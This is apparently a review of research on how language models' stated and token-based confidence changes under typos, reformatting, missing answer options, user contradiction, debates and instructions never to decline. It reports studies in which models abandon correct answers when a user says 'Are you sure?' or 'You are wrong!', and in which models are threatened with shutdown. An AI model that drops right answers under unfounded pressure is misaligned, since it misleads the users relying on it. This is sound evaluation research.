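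Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 to get a "predictability" score, where higher is better. This score depends on raw accuracy because the Brier score includes the uncertainty term, although they describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page, part of the study's online dashboard, lists a predictability of 0.844 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.156. GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time, so an agent that always stated 79.5% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.163 and a predictability of 0.837. GPT-5.5's confidence ratings improved on that by less than 0.01.

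The study also perturbed the tasks by paraphrasing the instructions, making tools fail at random, and changing data formats, but it measured robustness by accuracy alone. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, each robustness score is the accuracy under perturbation divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Neither the paper nor the dashboard's definitions include a separate Brier score for the perturbed runs. GPT-5.5's prompt robustness of 1.00 on τ-bench therefore shows that paraphrasing did not lower the model's accuracy, but not whether its confidence changed.

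## Experiments with typos, rewordings and changes of format

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) studied whether altered inputs harm calibration. They trained classifiers on images and text, then tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as photographs with growing amounts of blur. Calibration worsened along with accuracy, and the methods that were best calibrated on the original data often lost that lead on the altered data. For a language model, the everyday equivalents of such changes are misspelled, reworded and reformatted prompts, which leave the right answer unchanged.

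### Small effects in a small decision model

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran a similar test on five open-weight "decision models" with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Decision models choose among listed options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. Developers use them to route requests and sort cases. TypeSafe AI released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026.

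The questions came from three sets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. HANS uses the same task with misleading pairs. For instance, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", although the words are nearly the same. In the third set, the model reads artificial emergency-room notes and judges how urgently each patient needs care.

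Delaunay misspelled 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words, added an irrelevant sentence, or removed capitals and punctuation. Delaunay did not misspell "not", "never" or similar words, because that could reverse a sentence's meaning. The detailed results are for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, on 150 questions per set. The table shows some of the results from the multiple-choice version of the task.

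| Set and perturbation | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed | Change in ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 10% typos | −6.7 | 9% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| e-SNLI, 20% typos | −10.0 | 17% | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| e-SNLI, irrelevant sentence | −2.0 | 10% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| HANS, 10% typos | −2.7 | 12% | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| HANS, 20% typos | −13.3 | 27% | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
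| Triage, 20% typos | −1.3 | 3% | −0.011 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Triage, no capitals or punctuation | +2.7 | 9% | −0.032 (−0.06 to 0.01) |

Delaunay also posed each question in a yes/no version, which makes 30 comparisons in all. Only one interval, for HANS with 10% typos, clearly excludes zero. Among 30 intervals at the 95% level, one or two would exclude zero by chance even if the perturbations had no effect on calibration. But several intervals reach 0.09 or higher, so the data don't rule out a substantial worsening either. Two of the 30 comparisons carry no information. Misspelling 5% of the words in HANS changed no answers and left ECE unchanged, probably because the sentences are so short that 5% of their words rounds down to none.

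On the unaltered HANS questions, Tev1-0.8B had a mean confidence of 0.876 and an accuracy of 0.663. Its ECE was exactly the difference, 0.213, which happens when a model is overconfident in every confidence bin. If it was still overconfident in every bin after the 20% typos were added, they lowered its accuracy by 13 points and its confidence by about six. Confidence would then have fallen about half as much as accuracy, much as it did in the life-expectancy test, where the questions contained no typos. In the yes/no version of HANS, accuracy fell by 14 points but ECE also fell slightly, so confidence must have dropped about as much as accuracy. Delaunay's explanation is that the typos broke up the exact word matches that had led the model to make confident mistakes.

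Larger models changed their answers less often. With 20% typos on e-SNLI, Tev1-0.8B changed 17% of its answers, Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B each changed 8.3%, and Nimble-9B changed 5.0%. For Tev1-0.8B, the question set affected calibration more than any of the perturbations did, with an ECE of 0.037 on clean e-SNLI and 0.213 on clean HANS. The clean results don't support Delaunay's extension of this conclusion to models of every size, since Tev1-4B had an ECE of about 0.03 on both sets and Clef-27B did slightly better on HANS than on e-SNLI.

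All these figures use the probability of the top option as the confidence. This is different from the field named "confidence" that the models also return. In the four smaller models, that field measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so an answer with option probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 has a "confidence" of 0.632. An operator who read that field as the chance of being right would set the wrong threshold even on clean inputs.

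### Typos that lower accuracy but not confidence

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) report a much larger effect in *Unsure but Certain*, a study of diffusion language models. These models start from a blank answer and fill in its words over several steps, most certain first, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers mainly tested LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They swapped letters in 400 problems at a rate of 15% and computed confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

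| | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Estimated miscalibration term | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Estimated uncertainty term | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Estimated Brier score | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Accuracy fell by nearly 19 points, while confidence fell by less than one. Chance can't plausibly explain an accuracy drop that large on 400 matched problems.

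The last three rows are estimates from the rows above them. LLaDA's confidence varied so little that it can be treated as a single level, which makes the miscalibration term the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. On that basis, miscalibration accounts for the entire rise in the Brier score. The uncertainty term fell slightly because accuracy dropped below 50%. In the earlier example, by contrast, accuracy went from 90% to 70% and lost accuracy explained most of the rise. The results differ because LLaDA was already overconfident by 43 points before the typos, and squaring the gap magnifies the effect of any further widening. Had LLaDA started out calibrated, the same 18-point widening would have added only 0.03 to the miscalibration term.

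Yadav and colleagues present this as mainly a problem of diffusion models. They ran the same test on a second diffusion model, Dream, and on two ordinary left-to-right models of similar size.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, typos (95% interval) | Errors above 95% confidence, clean | Errors above 95% confidence, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 (0.518 to 0.632) | 100% | 99% |
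| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 (0.483 to 0.596) | 78% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | Left-to-right | 0.741 | 0.628 (0.570 to 0.686) | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left-to-right | 0.624 | 0.612 (0.554 to 0.668) | 8% | 9% |

With typos, both left-to-right models ranked their answers better than the diffusion models. But the typos didn't widen the average AUROC gap between the two types, which was 0.068 on clean text and 0.063 on misspelled text, and Llama's AUROC fell the most. Not every diffusion model stayed near maximum confidence, since the share of Dream's errors with more than 95% confidence dropped from 78% to 18%.

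Llama was poorly calibrated on the misspelled problems, even though only a small share of its errors had a confidence above 95%. It was right 31.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.576, which puts its average confidence at about 89%. About a third of its errors had a confidence of 90% or more, so a system with a 90% threshold would have accepted them.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that LLaDA stays so confident because it silently repairs a garbled problem into a coherent one, sometimes the wrong one, and its confidence reflects how well the answer fits the repaired version. To test this, they asked the model to rewrite each problem it had confidently got wrong and then solve its own rewrite. It reached the right answer 23% of the time and repeated its original mistake 27% of the time. The result fits the idea that models repair their input, but Llama's figures were almost identical, so the result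 can't explain why LLaDA is more confident than Llama after the repair.

A probe on LLaDA's internal activations distinguished clean problems from misspelled ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The same probe was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers (0.533), which is unsurprising because every problem in that test had typos. Yadav and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations at the answer's words to predict whether the answer was right. It reached 0.665, compared with 0.575 for the model's confidence. However, it needs labeled examples from each new task, and it helped on only five of eleven benchmarks. On WinoGrande, it lowered AUROC by 0.07. On the math problems, asking the model the same question once more and checking whether the answers agreed did better (0.711), and using ten extra answers did better still (0.842).

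They also trained LLaDA to respond to misspelled prompts as it does to clean ones. On the 400 problems, this raised accuracy from 37.2% to 40.5% and AUROC from 0.575 to 0.637, but ECE barely improved, from 0.610 to 0.581. A large improvement in calibration was unlikely because the clean responses that LLaDA learned to copy were overconfident.

### When a new format breaks the measurement

Changing the format of a prompt can change a model's answer even when the question's wording stays the same. Delaunay shuffled the order of the listed options, which changed 11.1% of Tev1-0.8B's answers, 2.9% of Tev1-4B's and fewer than 1% in two models with 9 billion parameters. Putting a related question before the yes/no question in the same request changed 22.4% of Tev1-0.8B's yes/no answers, compared with 0.9% when the yes/no question came first. Larger models were not always less affected by the preceding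 question, which changed 0.2% of Tev1-4B's answers but 13.1% of the larger Clef-Flash-9B's.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* measured how much the accuracy of text-generating models depends on the prompt's format. It gave ten open models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the same 500 questions from each of five benchmarks in several prompt styles. One style put the instruction before the question, another added three worked examples, and another left the instruction out. The measure is the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four of these styles.

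On SST-2, where models label film reviews as positive or negative, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini (interval 5 to 12) and 50 points (45 to 55) for Mistral 7B, which is nearly twice the size. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, Phi-4-mini had the larger spread, at 11 points compared with 1 for Mistral. Across the ten models, size was not reliably related to spread on any benchmark.

Some of these gaps are too large to be real losses of ability. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 92 points on SST-2, so its worst accuracy was at most 8%, while guessing would score about 50%. The scoring program probably couldn't find the answer in the model's output. The study demonstrates this failure in detail for a fifth prompt style.

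For that fifth style, the researchers asked five of the models to reason step by step before answering questions from ARC-Challenge. Average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, almost entirely because of a scoring error. The scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of each reply, but the replies now started with words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers had each model finish the same reasoning with a single letter, average accuracy was 80.8%.

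An error like this would also invalidate a calibration study. Suppose a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.796 and was right 79.6% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.16. If the scorer then marked only 14.2% of the answers as right, the Brier score would rise to 0.55 and the miscalibration term would go from zero to 0.43, even though the model hadn't changed. Researchers should therefore read some of the answers before attributing a sudden loss of calibration to a new format.

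A model can also fail to give a usable confidence under some prompts. After each answer, the researchers asked for a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0, always in the same words. On SST-2, Mistral 7B gave a usable number in at least 94% of its replies under three prompt styles, but in only 0.2% under the plainest one. A deferral system using that prompt would have had almost no confidence scores to compare with its threshold. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share to 32%, still far too low for practical use. A study that silently dropped the unusable replies would compare different sets of questions under each prompt.

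Confidence based on token probabilities can be either the raw probability of the chosen letter or that probability divided by the total for all the valid letters. Both versions go by the same name, but their ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, more than twice the largest change that typos produced in Delaunay's test. The difference also depended on the format. It averaged 0.085 when the instruction came first and 0.247 with worked examples, because the examples shifted probability away from the answer letter. The undivided version can therefore show a change in calibration between two formats even when the model's relative preference among the answers has stayed the same.

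On MMLU-Pro, the ECE of stated confidence was between 0.61 and 0.78 for the five main models, averaged over the prompt formats that produced enough usable numbers. The models were overconfident under every one of those formats, but the averages don't show whether the overconfidence grew from one format to the next.

### Confidence that ignores both wording and meaning

Accuracy and confidence usually change together in these experiments, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of rewording on confidence. Xia and colleagues separated the two with three measures that don't require an answer key. The measures track only how confidence changes when the meaning of an answer stays the same and when it doesn't.

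The robustness test put each question to a model with ten different instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It kept the replies that meant the same as the reply to the default instruction, and measured the standard deviation of the model's confidence across them. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation over all questions, so a score of 0.99 means that confidence typically varied by about one percentage point.

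The other two measures hold the instruction fixed and sample ten answers to each question, with some randomness. Xia and colleagues sorted the answers by meaning, using GPT-4o as the judge. Stability is computed like robustness, but across the answers in the largest group, which differ in wording and share a meaning. For sensitivity, let D(*G*, *H*) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group *G* and one from group *H*. The score is the average over questions of

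|D(largest group, smallest group) − D(largest group, largest group)|

For the question about the train that arrives at 14:55, seven sampled answers might give 14:55, each with a confidence of 0.90, and three might give 15:05, each with 0.88. Stability would then be a perfect 1, but sensitivity would be only 0.02, so the confidence would be almost no help in deciding which arrival time to believe.

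The tests covered four sets of factual questions and 11 models, ranging from those with 7 billion parameters to Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o. The averages below cover five of the ten confidence methods on two of those sets, SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure).

| Method | Robustness, SciQ / PopQA | Stability, SciQ / PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ / PopQA | ECE, SciQ / PopQA |
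|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.39 |
| P(True) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.33 |
| Probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Probe on the question (P(IK)) | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.08 |

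Stated confidence barely changed when the instruction was reworded or when the meaning of the answer changed. On PopQA, it was very stable but off by 61 points on average. Robustness therefore doesn't indicate good calibration, since a model that always stated 90% confidence would get a perfect robustness score of 1.

The probe on the question shows how a method can be well calibrated but have no sensitivity. It reads the model's activations before the answer exists, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question right. Xia and colleagues suspect that lack of access to the answer also explains the wider pattern, since methods that use information from the answer tend to be more sensitive. This doesn't explain stated confidence, which the model writes with access to its answer.

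The sensitivity scores can be misleading. Two different answers may both be wrong, in which case both should get the same low confidence. The measure also ignores direction, so a method can score well by raising its confidence in the wrong answer. In the simulation described earlier, pure noise scores 0.18, about the same as token probabilities and P(True) on SciQ, though these two methods are much more stable than noise.

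The rewording was also very mild, because the question never changed. The trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, which reworded the request for confidence, found larger shifts. The robustness measure drops any reply whose meaning changed, so it leaves out cases in which rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one. When sensitivity is low, a model's confidence hardly depends on which answer it gives, so a wrong answer caused by a typo would probably get about the same confidence as the right one. LLaDA's results seem to fit this pattern, although Xia and colleagues did not test it.

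### How much accuracy frontier models lose

Most of the models discussed so far are small. The best measurements on frontier models are of accuracy rather than calibration. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning.

| Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5: points lost | GPT-5: points lost |
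|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Average over all perturbations | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Before any changes, Claude scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. Paraphrasing made almost no difference for Claude, and only changes to words and letters had a noticeable effect. GPT-5 lost more in three of the four categories, but people who use it with more reasoning might see smaller losses. Writing out its reasoning reduced Claude's loss slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4, on the word-level changes that did the most harm. The open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, lost between 1 and 3 points on average, so the frontier models were not clearly more robust.

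These losses alone don't show what happened to confidence, and Romanou and colleagues asked the two commercial models only for the answer letter. The agent study discussed earlier doesn't show what happened to confidence either.

The accuracy losses give an idea of how much calibration could suffer. Suppose Claude had stated 78.6% confidence in every answer both before and after the word-level changes, which left its accuracy at 75.4%. Its Brier score would rise by about 0.018, with 0.017 from lost accuracy and 0.001 from miscalibration. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a rise of 0.027, with 0.003 from miscalibration. If Claude had already been overconfident by ten points, the increase from miscalibration would be about 0.0075 instead of 0.001. On these assumptions, ordinary typos would only slightly worsen a frontier model's overall calibration, even if its confidence didn't change at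 all.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers, because right answers that turn wrong and wrong answers that turn right cancel out. When Delaunay added an irrelevant sentence to the e-SNLI questions, accuracy fell by two points but 10% of the answers changed. In a deferral system, the effect of the new errors depends on how many of them have high confidence, and that number can be large or small even when the net loss of accuracy is small.

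Detecting a small shift in the gap between a frontier model's confidence and its accuracy would take a large test. If a tenth of the model's answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points with 150 questions and 0.7 points with 2,000. A test with 150 questions would usually miss a three-point shift in the gap.

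## Experiments with misleading, missing or contradicting information

Misleading, missing or contradicting information can affect a model far more than typos or changes of format, which leave the right answer unchanged. Experimenters can add wrong options or contradicting facts, remove something the model needs, or press the model to change its answer. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos and similar damage to words lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.5 points. When other researchers deleted the correct option from 500 medical questions, GPT-5 went from answering 83% correctly to choosing a wrong option 81% of the time, while its average confidence fell by only 12 points.

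Some of these experiments, including the one on the newest models, measured accuracy but not confidence with the altered information, so we can't tell how many of the resulting errors would pass a confidence threshold.

### Added options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions with and without answer options, and had each model state its confidence both times. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors) written by GPT-4o mini. The questions came from SimpleQA (the hardest set), FaVIQ, and TriviaQA (the easiest).

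| Model and question set | Accuracy, own answer | Accuracy, four options | ECE, own answer | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
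| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

Giving the models answer options lowered ECE in 25 of 27 comparisons. Chhikara took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before deciding. But the options also included the right answer, which makes the task much easier, and the resulting rise in accuracy probably explains most of the improvement. If the models were overconfident in every bin, GPT-4o mini's mean confidence on SimpleQA fell from about 83% to 79% while its accuracy rose by 39 points, and Llama 3 8B's mean confidence fell from about 86% to 80% with a similar rise in accuracy.

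The two exceptions are GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on TriviaQA. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence on questions that were already easy, but the figures for GPT-4o don't fit that explanation. GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time, so 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only about 0.045. Its ECE was 0.083, so at least part of that must come from underconfidence.

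On SimpleQA, showing GPT-4o the right answer among distractors turned 1,569 of its failures into right answers, but the distractors also led it to fail 137 questions it had previously answered correctly. Models also declined to answer less often when they had options. Gemma 2 9B left 33% of SimpleQA unattempted when it had to write its own answers, but less than 2% when it could pick from a list. Distractors can also be used to recalibrate models, but this experiment can't separate any such benefit from the benefit of seeing the right answer.

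### Facts that arrive one at a time

A conversation can also add facts that overturn an earlier conclusion. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates such conversations with made-up words, so that a model can't answer from memory. A conversation might start with the facts that velks can swim and that a dorrin is a kind of velk, and later add that one branch of the velks cannot swim. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether the dorrin can swim, and an algorithm works out the right answer.

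For conversations about branching families like this one, Sadhu and colleagues measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. They then compared Brier scores when a relevant new fact was one or two steps away from the thing in question with scores when it was further away. The "easy" and "hard" conversations differ in how large and deep the family is.

| Model | Change in Brier score, easy | Change in Brier score, hard |
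|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.028 | +0.157 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.032 | +0.146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.112 | +0.131 |
| Gemma-4-26B (mixture of experts) | +0.131 | +0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.080 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | −0.003 | +0.049 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | +0.068 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.078 | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.031 | −0.170 |

Gemma-4-31B's Brier score rose the most, from 0.044 on short chains to 0.201 on long ones in the hard conversations. Sadhu and colleagues describe such rises as worsening calibration, but a drop in accuracy alone could cause them. On the right-or-wrong version of the score, a perfectly calibrated model with a single confidence level would go from 0.044 to 0.201 if its accuracy fell from about 95% to 72%. The change in a model's score is also a poor guide to how good the score is. Gemma-4-E4B improved on long chains, but only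 from 0.715 to about 0.65, which is still far worse than Gemma-4-31B's worst score.

GPT-5.1 improved the most over longer chains but did very badly in another part of the same benchmark, where the facts concern general rules and their exceptions. When it had answered yes and the next fact defeated that conclusion, it revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. When the next fact supported its answer, its accuracy was 94 percentage points higher. GPT-5 mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy gap between supporting and defeating facts from 67 points to 1, but GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 67 points.

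Models should ignore facts about other branches of the family, and most did. In the easy conversations, GPT-5.1 switched to a wrong answer after 0.9% of such facts, compared with 36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Incomplete evidence may also be risky. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models' answers and confidence change in conversation, cites Lathkar's finding that when a question requires several facts from retrieved documents, confirming one intermediate fact can increase the rate of confident wrong answers, and that the rate falls once the evidence is complete. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, a document that names the director but not the birthplace could make a model more confident in the wrong town. In the experiments in *Not One Belief*, only evidence that contained the answer word for word corrected errors that had persisted when the question was repeated.

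### Removing the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted that option as right and everything else as wrong. The five models stated a confidence with each answer, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 or higher counted as an unsafe confident error.

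In the table, each arrow runs from the original questions to the altered ones. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Counted as right | Mean confidence | Confident wrong answers, share of all answers | Confident wrong answers, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 19.2% | 0.81 → 0.69 | 3.4% → 18.6% | 20% → 23% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 38.2% | 0.91 → 0.86 | 18.0% → 42.8% | 83% → 69% |
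| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 36.8% | 0.90 → 0.87 | 24.8% → 42.4% | 84% → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 15.6% | 0.91 → 0.97 | 22.2% → 82.8% | 89% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 23.8% | 0.99 → 1.00 | 49.8% → 76.0% | 99% → 100% |

GPT-5's confident wrong answers rose more than fivefold, mostly because it made nearly five times as many errors. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have caught 80% of its errors on the original questions and 77% on the altered ones. Filtering by GPT-4o's confidence worked somewhat better after the deletion, but still missed more than two thirds of the errors. GPT-5's advantage therefore came mainly from its lower confidence on every kind of question, and only slightly from any reaction to the missing option. Llama 3 became more confident as its answers got worse. Its published rates are slightly inconsistent, since one table gives a rate of 79.8% for all its wrong answers,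 which is lower than the rate for its confident wrong answers alone. In the last column, every answer except "insufficient information" is assumed to be wrong.

GPT-5's calibration got much worse, with ECE rising from 0.040 to 0.600. The Brier score's miscalibration term can't be smaller than the square of ECE, so it was at least 0.36 on the altered questions. ECE was larger than the 50-point gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is possible only if GPT-5 was underconfident in some bins. It may have stated low confidence when it chose "insufficient information", as if the number described its medical knowledge instead of the chosen option.

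The design probably overstates the failure. Deleting the correct option leaves the clinical description intact, so a model could work out the diagnosis, fail to find it in the list, reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false, and choose the closest remaining option. This could explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models on the original questions, chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o. An option such as "none of the above" would have made the test fairer.

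The experiment also made two changes at once, one of which was to add an option to abstain, which the original questions lacked. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) suggests that this addition matters. In its tests on medical questions, adding an option to abstain affected models' uncertainty much more than leaving out key details did. A control with all four original options plus "insufficient information" would have separated the two effects.

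Stated confidence and token probabilities differed widely in the smaller models. On the altered questions, Llama 3 stated 97% confidence on average, but the mean probability of its chosen option was 0.28, barely above 0.25, the lowest possible value for the most likely of four options. A system using that probability would have deferred nearly every case. Whether the deletion lowered the probability or it was already that low is unclear without the same figure for the original questions.

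Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding notes to intact questions. The strongest note said that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. With that note, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its confidence from 0.81 to 0.80. The notes removed no information and accuracy held up, so good calibration required little change in confidence, although the researchers treat such steady confidence as a failure to register uncertainty. The strongest note did help one overconfident model, GPT-4o mini. Its mean confidence fell by only four points, but its confident wrong answers fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of all answers.

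### Doubt and contradiction from the user

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer without offering any evidence. They replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
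| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

The user gave the same reply to right and wrong answers, so the reply was no evidence of whether an answer was right. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when asked this, but abandoned 93 right answers when the user said its answer was wrong. Some change could be reasonable in ordinary use, where a person who objects may know something. This justifies Claude's changes better than those of GPT-5.2, which did worse after a mild question than after a flat contradiction.

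In a third conversation, Saadat and Nemzer asked each model for its confidence in the original answer, from 1 to 100. They added that number to the model's total if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Like the absolute error, this total rewards claiming certainty, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer interpreted as a sign that it was the best calibrated. It gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by answering 100 every time.

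The totals are more informative for the two models that gave way when challenged. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 and Claude 7,876, whereas constant certainty would have scored 6,600 and 6,200. Those scores are possible only if the models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by at least 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 24 points for Claude. Both models' confidence before the challenge therefore helped to identify errors, but they still abandoned right answers after it.

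Saadat and Nemzer never asked for confidence after a challenge, so their experiment can't show whether the new wrong answers came with lower confidence. If a deferral system records confidence with the first answer but acts on the revised one, it pairs each new error with the confidence reported for the right answer that the error replaced.

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) notes that whether confidence stays calibrated during a conversation is underexplored. *Not One Belief* summarizes one result by Zhang and colleagues, who found that persuasion worsened ECE measured turn by turn. The probability the model assigned to its wording could even rise as it switched to a wrong answer. In such a case, asking for confidence again after the persuasion would not solve the problem.

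### Debates in which both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tracked how confident models were of winning as a debate went on. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, argued for or against policy proposals in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, the model privately bet from 0 to 100 on winning. The researchers then repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself.

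| Debate | Mean bet after opening | Mean bet after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, with bets visible to the opponent | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Copies, told to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 |

Only one side of a debate can win, so the two sides' probabilities of winning should average 50%, whichever side argues better. Any excess over 50% measures overconfidence without a judge. In debates between different models, this excess grew from 23 points at the start to 33 at the end. The miscalibration term of the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the excess, so its minimum rose from 0.05 to 0.11. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides finished with a bet above 75%. Telling the models to consider how they might lose cut the increase to three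 points, without lowering their opening bets.

The bets are an imperfect measure of belief. The winner kept its stake and took its opponent's, so a model's own bet affected only how much it could lose, and it had no incentive under the rules to bet its honest probability. In one debate, a model reasoned that its copy would bet high and that it should therefore bet the maximum. Such strategy could account for some of the excess, but it doesn't obviously explain why bets kept rising from round to round.

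Prasad and Nguyen also tried to determine who had won each debate, using six AI judges. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of the debates and favored the side opposing the proposal in 72%. A Brier score would mean little without trustworthy verdicts. The experiment shows that the debaters' average confidence moved further from 50%, the only average that can be correct when one of two sides wins, but not whether the more confident side tended to argue better.

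### Instructions never to decline

A system's own developer can put pressure on the model, and many applications include an instruction always to give an answer. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested how such instructions affect 11 models. In the 291 tasks, the models had to recognize unanswerable questions, ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, or find errors in a draft solution. Each model did every task three times per condition. The added instruction depended on the task. For the questions, the models were told to choose a letter and not to refuse or say that information was missing. For the draft solutions, they were told that the solution was correct.

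Kumar set out to study threats, such as a message that someone would shut the model down, but the threats alone made almost no difference. The instruction lowered accuracy in eight models, whether it came with a threat or a harmless message.

| Model | Points lost, threat and instruction | Points lost, harmless message and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.8 | 17.0 |
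| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.0 | 3.4 |

The evidence for Gemma 3 27B is weak in the harmless condition, where its loss would not survive a correction for testing 11 models.

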